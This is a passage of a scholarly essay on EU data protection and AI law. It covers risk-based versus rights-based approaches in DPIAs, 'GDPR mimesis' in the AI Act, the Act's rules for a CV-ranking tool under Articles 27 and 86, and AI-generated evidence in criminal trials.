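*A risk to a right?* warns about merging risks and rights because a forecast is different from a verdict. Van Dijk and colleagues wrote the paper in connection with a VUB project, *A Risk for a Right?*, which ran from 2015 to 2018 under Serge Gutwirth, with van Dijk as co-supervisor and Gellert as collaborator. The project description notes that courts have traditionally dealt with rights, and the people who manage organisations with risks. A court usually looks back at one dispute, hears both sides and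 decides whether somebody violated a right. A risk manager looks ahead at many possible events and normally accepts that some will happen.

Van Dijk and colleagues compared how different practices relate risks to rights, and used the comparison to look for gaps in DPIAs. They thought assessors could learn from courts and environmental governance. According to Quelle, they suggest that a controller carrying out a DPIA acts as "a court for upstream adjudication", meaning that it judges a conflict over rights before it arises. The DPIA compares poorly with a court, because the company in the CV example would be judging its own software and might never hear from an applicant.

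Gellert co-wrote this warning shortly before he proposed compliance risk. One can read his proposal as an attempt to address the warning, because it lets controllers assess risk without letting them trade away the principles, though it does not supply the missing opponent.

Malgieri and Santos think lawyers exaggerate the contrast between rights, which are either respected or violated, and risk, which comes in degrees. They see interferences with rights as a spectrum from ordinary social contact to outright violation, and think assessors can and should measure their severity. They propose several parameters for this, covering effects on individuals, groups and society, because they think counting "harms" alone leaves out too much.

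They have a point, because judges consider how serious an interference is before deciding whether it was justified, so severity already matters in the law of rights. Measuring severity would help the CV company decide which fault to repair first, but it would not settle how many violations the company may leave unrepaired, which was the more troubling part of merging the two ideas.

Van Dijk is leading a project on risk until the end of 2027, according to a record for d.pia.lab (2025), the VUB laboratory on impact assessments. The project treats risk as "a subjective phenomenon" and brings cognitive science into data protection law.

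### De Hert on impact assessment

De Hert has written about what an impact assessment should contain, and he draws his standard from human rights law rather than the study of risk.

De Hert's main statement is the chapter *A human rights perspective on privacy and data protection impact assessment* (2012). Wright, Finn and Rodrigues (2013) quote its central distinction in *A Comparative Analysis of Privacy Impact Assessment in Six Countries*. De Hert saw a data protection impact assessment as a compliance check. It consists of a checklist of the rules that apply to the kind of data and to whoever is processing them, "No more and no less". A true impact assessment adds what he calls qualitative requirements, which concern legality, legitimacy, participation and "especially, proportionality".

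The chapter takes these requirements mostly from the European Convention on Human Rights. The use of a technology must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim. It must leave the core of privacy intact, be necessary in a democratic society, and not give anyone unlimited discretion. It should also be the least intrusive suitable method and respect other human rights. A compliance check of the CV tool would examine whether the company has a legal ground and deletes the CVs on time. De Hert's assessment would also examine whether the company needs software to rank people at all.

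A proportionality test can therefore lead to a different result from a risk score. A small intrusion may be unjustified if its purpose is trivial, and a larger one may be acceptable if it is the only way to protect something important.

De Hert and Gellert both connect the DPIA with compliance, but in different ways. In 2012, De Hert treated compliance as the lower standard, which an assessor had to go beyond to find out whether a project respected privacy. Gellert includes the consequences for people's rights in the concept of compliance itself.

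The law has since moved some way towards De Hert's position, because the GDPR requires a DPIA to cover necessity and proportionality. The effect in practice depends on the authorities. Quelle observes that the Working Party, in its later DPIA guidelines, does not explicitly ask whether the operation as a whole strikes a fair balance, while the Belgian authority does ask controllers to look for one. In 2022, De Hert and Lazcoz used the DPIA as a test of whether human intervention is meaningful.

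De Hert has also written about precaution. Galetta and De Hert (2014), in *Complementing the Surveillance Law Principles of the ECtHR with its Environmental Law Principles*, reviewed the Strasbourg Court's judgments on surveillance. The Court normally checks legality, legitimacy and proportionality, and sometimes looks more closely at whether the surveillance was necessary and whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough. But it does not treat all surveillance as relevant to privacy. Galetta and De Hert propose adding four principles from the Court's environmental cases: participation, precaution, access to information and access to justice.

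Gellert's article on precaution, published a year later, concerned how to regulate data processing in general, whereas Galetta and De Hert wanted better standards for a court that judges states. Their principles would give affected people information, a say and a remedy. This fits De Hert's older view that the state must answer for the whole system of protection.

De Hert says less about the GDPR's concept of risk. His articles with Papakonstantinou assess the regulation as a whole. In *The proposed data protection Regulation replacing Directive 95/46/EC* (2012), they discussed DPIAs under the heading of "soft law" and called the proposal "a cause for celebration for human rights". Its subtitle described the proposal as "a sound system for the protection of individuals". Their article on the final text, *The new General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), turned that phrase into a question,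 "Still a sound system for the protection of individuals?" The idea of compliance risk is Gellert's, and nothing in these articles justifies attributing it to De Hert.

### Who decides what compliance requires

Gellert's 2020 book, *The Risk-Based Approach to Data Protection*, keeps the idea of compliance risk and places it within a theory of regulation. Older data protection law worked by command and control, in which the legislature prescribes conduct and an authority checks compliance. Under the risk-based approach, a form of meta-regulation, the legislature sets the goals, and organisations work out the detailed standards and how to meet them.

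The GDPR is only partly risk-based. Tomíšek (2022), reviewing Gellert's *The Risk-Based Approach to Data Protection*, explains that controllers can choose how to apply the principles but not whether to apply them. For instance, the CV company must tell applicants what it does with their data, but it has some freedom in how it tells them. Gellert thinks a fundamental right can justify such a fixed minimum. He adds that some of the principles may be less universal than they appear, a doubt the Working Party did not express in 2014.

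The book also softens the contrast he drew in 2016. The two approaches may become hard to tell apart in practice, and the real difference may lie in the ideas behind them.

Its criticisms of risk management are more worrying for the people affected. Whoever carries out the assessment decides which risks to consider and how to weigh them, often without objective grounds. The approach also assumes controllers are best placed to judge the risks of their own activities. Gellert doubts this and points to bad experiences in the financial sector, where regulators applied the approach too liberally. Tomíšek, a practising lawyer, adds that many controllers lack the expertise and money to assess risks properly.

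Quelle is more hopeful. Tick-box compliance can leave people badly protected, and attention to risk could move controllers towards protecting people's rights in substance. This works only if controllers and supervisory authorities handle it well. The danger is that the law relies on controllers to define better compliance, or "compliance 2.0".

Kloza and colleagues argue that identifying risks is an obligation of means, which limits what an authority can demand of a controller. The controller must make reasonable efforts, but it is not liable merely because something happened that its assessment had missed. They also doubt that anyone can fully achieve the objective assessment the GDPR's preamble calls for, because people differ in their attitudes to risk and tend to conclude that they have done enough. This standard is fair to a careful company, but a company can carry out a respectable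 assessment and still make a hundred wrongful rejections.

Authorities sometimes check DPIAs. Kloza and colleagues report that two Belgian airports received fines in 2022 for inadequate DPIAs. In the same year, the Dutch authority fined the national police for not doing a DPIA before sending camera cars through Rotterdam to catch people who broke social-distancing rules. An authority can easily prove that a DPIA is missing, but to find one inadequate it needs some basis for disagreeing with the controller's judgement.

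To give risk assessments more of a basis, Kloza and colleagues propose a shared database of the possible bad consequences of data processing. Assessors could filter it, for example by the type of person affected, and people would update it as technology and society changed. The database would make it harder for a company to claim that it had never thought of an obvious danger, though the company would still have to decide how much that danger matters.

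## From the GDPR to the AI Act

The AI Act lists recruitment software as high-risk, so a company that uses it to rank CVs no longer decides alone how serious the risk to applicants is. Scholars disagree about whether the Act breaks with the GDPR or continues it. De Hert sees a good deal of continuity, which he considers excessive.

### GDPR mimesis

In 2021 Vagelis Papakonstantinou and De Hert noticed that the EU's new technology laws were starting to look alike. In a European Law Blog post, *Post GDPR EU laws and their GDPR mimesis*, they called the copying of the GDPR's definitions, rules and institutions into later laws "GDPR mimesis". The Commission had not yet published its draft AI Act, so they worked from a proposal by the European Parliament. A year later, they applied the idea to the Commission's draft in *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU*.

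The copying takes three forms. In definitional mimesis, a new law creates roles like the GDPR's, with a decision-maker, people affected by the decisions and sometimes intermediaries between them. In substantive mimesis, it adopts similar principles and rules. In institutional mimesis, it sets up new authorities to enforce it, usually with a European board to coordinate them. Many EU laws contain special definitions or create an agency, so Papakonstantinou and De Hert speak of GDPR mimesis only when all three forms appear together. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, does not qualify. Its national coordinators and European board resemble the GDPR's, but its definitions and rules build on an older directive on e-commerce.

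The draft AI Act passes the test, in their view. Its "provider" makes the decisions, importers and distributors act as intermediaries, and "users" are passive recipients. Its rules include an exemption for private use, certification, a register of AI systems, a requirement that foreign companies appoint an EU representative and, "perhaps most importantly, the principle of accountability". National authorities would enforce it, under a European AI Board.

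The comparison of roles is the weakest part. A "user" in the draft was an organisation that used an AI system under its own authority, such as the company ranking CVs. Under the GDPR, that company is normally the controller. The draft's definitions gave no role to the applicant, who would be the data subject. The authors come close to conceding this in a footnote, where they say that the draft gave users no rights and call this a notable difference from the GDPR.

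They also match roles in other laws to GDPR roles inconsistently. The European Law Blog post pairs the "data holders" of the Data Governance Act, a law on data sharing, with the GDPR's data subjects, but the 2022 article pairs them with controllers. If mimesis requires all three forms, the draft AI Act is a doubtful case, though the institutions clearly resemble each other.

### The product safety view

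Another common view is that the AI Act descends from EU product safety law, which covers products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under these laws, a manufacturer checks its product against legal requirements and declares that it conforms, and authorities then monitor the market for dangerous goods. The AI Act follows much the same sequence for high-risk systems. IAPP's *EU Digital Laws* (2026), a guide from an association of privacy professionals, classes the Act as product safety regulation and notes that its regulatory logic differs from the GDPR's, even though both laws use risk.

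Papakonstantinou and De Hert answer this view in another footnote. They accept the outward similarity, which the Commission acknowledged, but find the GDPR's rights-based approach "unmissable". They say the general framework for product laws does not burden companies with a principle of accountability or require its authorities to be "impartial and objective", and has no equivalent of the AI Board.

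Their argument is stronger for the board than for accountability. The draft articles they cite for accountability require providers and importers to give the authorities documents that demonstrate conformity. The EU's 2008 template for product legislation puts nearly the same duty on manufacturers. Both traditions include a duty to prove compliance, so we can't tell from its presence in the AI Act which one the drafters took it from. Calling a text rights-based is also odd when it gave rejected applicants no rights of their own. The Act probably draws on both traditions, and its rules for high-risk systems are closer to product law.

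### Whether the copying does harm

The 2021 post first answers "Yes and no" to the question of whether GDPR mimesis is such a bad thing, then concludes that it is "ultimately a bad thing". One reason is complexity. The same company could be a controller under the GDPR, a data holder under the Data Governance Act and a developer under the AI rules, and lawyers and authorities would have to deal with all these roles at once. The EU could also end up creating another set of special roles and another state body for every new technology. The post adds that lawmakers, like anyone who builds on the work of others, must at some point contribute something of their own.

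Their most interesting objection is that a law will disappoint people if it creates a body that resembles a data protection authority but has weaker powers. Under the GDPR, people across Europe have learned to expect an authority that will listen to their complaints and can fine those who infringe their rights. The post gives the example of the European Data Innovation Board. Its name recalls the European Data Protection Board, which can take binding decisions, but it is only a group of experts.

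Papakonstantinou and De Hert kept this verdict in 2022 but gave more space to the opposing view. This time they also read the copying as a sign of the EU's confidence in a model that had worked. They called for further study of whether the GDPR is worth replicating and whether its protective outlook harms Europe's approach to new technology. Their 2024 book on the subject still has GDPR mimesis in its subtitle.

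The adopted Act partly confirms the worry over expectations. Its authorities can impose heavy fines, up to 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, compared with a maximum of 4% under the GDPR, but the right to complain is much weaker than under the GDPR. Under Article 85, anyone who believes the Act has been infringed can complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority must investigate a complaint as far as appropriate and tell the complainant the outcome, and the complainant can go to court if it does nothing. Article 85 contains none of these guarantees, so a person who expects the same treatment from an AI authority may well be disappointed.

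### Who assesses the risk

Gellert's *The role of the risk-based approach in the General data protection Regulation* (2021), subtitled "Business as usual?", compared the GDPR with the draft AI Act. By the categories of his 2020 book, the draft was a departure because it was closer to command and control than to the meta-regulation he saw in the GDPR.

In *The Ambiguous Risk-Based Approach of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Dunn and De Gregorio describe the GDPR as bottom-up, because controllers assess the risks of their own processing and choose the measures to reduce them. They describe the draft AI Act as top-down, because the legislature decided which practices were too dangerous to allow and which systems were high-risk. The Commission could amend the high-risk list, guided by the draft's criteria for assessing risk. Developers of high-risk systems had to run a risk management system,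 but they had to follow detailed rules in doing so. The Digital Services Act falls in between, since the law sorts online services into tiers and the largest platforms then assess their own risks.

In a longer article in the Common Market Law Review (2022), De Gregorio and Dunn warned that such different styles could fragment EU law and affect the rule of law. They still found that the laws share an aim, an "optimal" balance between innovation and the protection of rights. That aim would fit most regulation, so their contrast between the laws is more informative.

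Dunn and De Gregorio argue that controllers are accountable under the GDPR because the law lets them choose their own measures. The AI Act leaves less choice, so there is less to answer for. But Papakonstantinou and De Hert found accountability in the same draft of the Act. Both pairs can be right, because a company can have to prove that it followed detailed rules it had no say in, while it has to justify its own judgement only where the law left room for it. De Hert and Lazcoz's plan for testing human reviewers needs this second kind of accountability, since it requires a bank to defend an arrangement it designed itself.

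The adopted Act is somewhat less top-down than the draft. Developers can now contest the high-risk label for listed systems that do not profile people, and some organisations that use high-risk systems must assess how those systems affect fundamental rights. Dunn and De Gregorio's remark that the law hardly delegates risk assessment was fair in 2022 but now needs qualifying.

### The CV-ranking tool under the adopted Act

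The company's CV-ranking tool is a high-risk AI system, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses and the tool profiles applicants. The duties of the tool's developer include examining the training data for bias. The company, now called the "deployer", must assign competent people to oversee the tool and must tell applicants that it is using such a system. None of these duties sets a limit on wrongful rejections. If 90 of the 100 people wrongly rejected are women, the bias checks ought to reveal the disparity, but whether the company has discriminated unlawfully is mainly a matter for equality law.

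Article 27 of the AI Act introduced the fundamental rights impact assessment, which was not in the Commission's draft. Before using the system, the deployer must describe whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, how people will oversee it and what will happen if things go wrong. The deployer must then notify the authority of the results. The duty covers only public bodies, certain private providers of services to the public, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance (Bieker 2024, *The Evolution of Risk in EU Data Law*).

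A bank that scores loan applicants must therefore carry out the assessment, but an ordinary private employer that ranks CVs does not have to, although being refused a job can harm someone as much as being refused a loan. The employer may still need to carry out a DPIA under the GDPR.

Article 86 helps the applicant more, because it lets a person who has suffered a significant adverse decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the system's output and omits the word "solely", so the company can't avoid it by having somebody glance at each rejection. This partly answers Lazcoz and De Hert's complaint that people lose their right to information about a decision as soon as a human takes part in it. The 2022 observation about missing rights therefore needs qualifying.

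An applicant who learns from an explanation that the software misread her CV has no right under Article 86 of the AI Act to make anyone look at it again. For human intervention she must rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which still covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026, the AI Act's duties for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The delay covers Article 27 but not Article 86. However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are also delayed. Until those rules apply, applicants will probably have to rely on the GDPR.

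### Two criticisms of the risk-based approach

In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer and Hidvegi argue that the AI Act protects human rights less effectively because it moves away from the GDPR's rights-based approach. They note that industry has celebrated the change, and they expect other countries to copy it. Papakonstantinou and De Hert read the draft Act in almost the opposite way, finding the GDPR's rights-based approach unmistakable in it. Leufer and Hidvegi's reading of the draft is more convincing, although the GDPR they use for comparison is itself partly risk-based.

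Ebers makes the opposite complaint in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks risk is the right basis for regulating AI, but that important provisions of the Act do not really follow it. He thinks this can be fixed because the Act contains enough tools to implement it in line with actual risk.

For example, a tool that sorts a dozen job applications for a village bakery can get the same risk label as one that screens thousands for a multinational. Ebers's approach might justify lighter duties for the bakery's tool. Leufer and Hidvegi's concern would remain even if every label were accurate, because a rejected applicant would still have only the protection that the law attaches to the label.

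The two criticisms are compatible if the law separates the developer's duties from the applicant's rights. The developer's paperwork could depend on the actual risk, while every applicant kept the same right to an explanation. The Article 29 Working Party made a similar distinction for data protection in 2014. The AI Act does not, because the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only to systems labelled high-risk. Someone harmed by a system that is not on the high-risk list has no right to an explanation under the Act, however serious the harm.

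VUB's d.pia.lab raised related problems when the Commission consulted on high-risk classification in July 2025. Calvi, Casiraghi and colleagues (2025) wrote the laboratory's response, *Contribution to "targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk"*. Its seven authors include Niels van Dijk but not De Hert.

The laboratory doubts that multiplying probability by severity is enough when fundamental rights conflict. A deployer may have to decide which right takes priority, and it needs guidance on necessity and proportionality to do so. De Hert made proportionality central to impact assessment in 2012, although the laboratory bases its argument on the AI Act. In its submission, the laboratory also asks for a questionnaire that deployers cannot complete by ticking boxes or fully automate. It wants the questionnaire to build on any existing DPIA and add the rights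 that data protection doesn't cover, such as freedom of assembly. It also wants deployers to consider how several AI systems in one organisation might together make bias worse or remedies harder to reach.

Much of the submission concerns inconsistent or overlapping laws. The GDPR's definition of biometric data requires that the data can uniquely identify a person, whereas the AI Act's doesn't. A large platform may face separate risk assessments under the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, each with its own timetable. This is good evidence for Papakonstantinou and De Hert's prediction about complexity, but it doesn't show that copying the GDPR caused the complexity. The two definitions of biometric data cause trouble because the legislature didn't copy the GDPR closely enough.

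The laboratory thinks legislators should reconsider some uses that the Act permits as high-risk, especially in border management, where critics have described certain systems as discriminatory or pseudoscientific. It also points to harm from systems that use no personal data. In Canada, according to the submission, an AI system for monitoring food safety failed to flag an outbreak, and people died. The GDPR would not normally cover such a system, and the laboratory thinks safeguards like accuracy, oversight and the ability to contest decisions should also apply to sensitive uses of this kind.

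### Inferred emotions and AI-generated evidence

De Hert's recent work with Georgios Bouchagiar, a postdoctoral researcher at VUB, examines these questions in criminal justice, where the state itself uses the AI. The Cyber & Data Security Lab's 2025 review lists two of their pieces. "Against self-incrimination in the AI era", published in December 2025, seeks protection for inferred emotions. The other, on AI-generated evidence in European courts, calls in its title for "further activation of evidence law, defence rights and human oversight".

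Emotion recognition bears on self-incrimination because software may label a suspect's face or voice as fearful or guilty even if the suspect refuses to answer a question. The AI Act offers limited help because, as Tech Policy Press' *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy* explains, its ban on inferring emotions covers only work and education. Elsewhere, including in police work, such systems are generally lawful if they meet the high-risk requirements.

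According to a summary of Bouchagiar's *Leave Us Alone, But Also Let Us Be Opaque* (2026), the Parliament had wanted an unconditional ban for law enforcement. Bouchagiar wants to restore that ban and to keep evidence of this kind out of criminal trials. He also proposes a human right to "opacity", which would bar the state from accessing a person's unconscious emotional life, whatever the public interest. He thinks classifying inferred emotions as sensitive data is not enough, because the authorities could still invoke exceptions. Bouchagiar makes these demands in a post that De Hert did not sign.

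De Hert and Bouchagiar's views on evidence are clearer in an earlier article about American law, *Specific Laws Governing Use of AI in Criminal Procedure* (2023). They found that American judges were becoming more critical of AI after a period of accepting almost anything that looked scientific. In *State v. Puloka*, a court refused to admit a video that AI software had enhanced. The software used opaque methods to show what the model "thinks" should be there, so the result did not reliably show what had happened. De Hert and Bouchagiar also argue that the right to privacy requires clear rules about particular uses of AI.

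At least on paper, the AI Act provides the human oversight called for in the 2025 title, but very little of the rest. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* describes how the Act protects people by placing duties on those who develop and use police AI. A defendant needs to be able to examine the evidence and have a judge exclude it if it is unreliable, but the Act has no general rule on when a criminal court may admit AI output. eucrim's *Guest Editorial* (2026) likewise says it is still necessary to examine whether the EU's rules on procedural rights need updating for AI-generated evidence. For now, a European court considering a video like the one in *Puloka* would have to rely mainly on national evidence law and the right to a fair trial.
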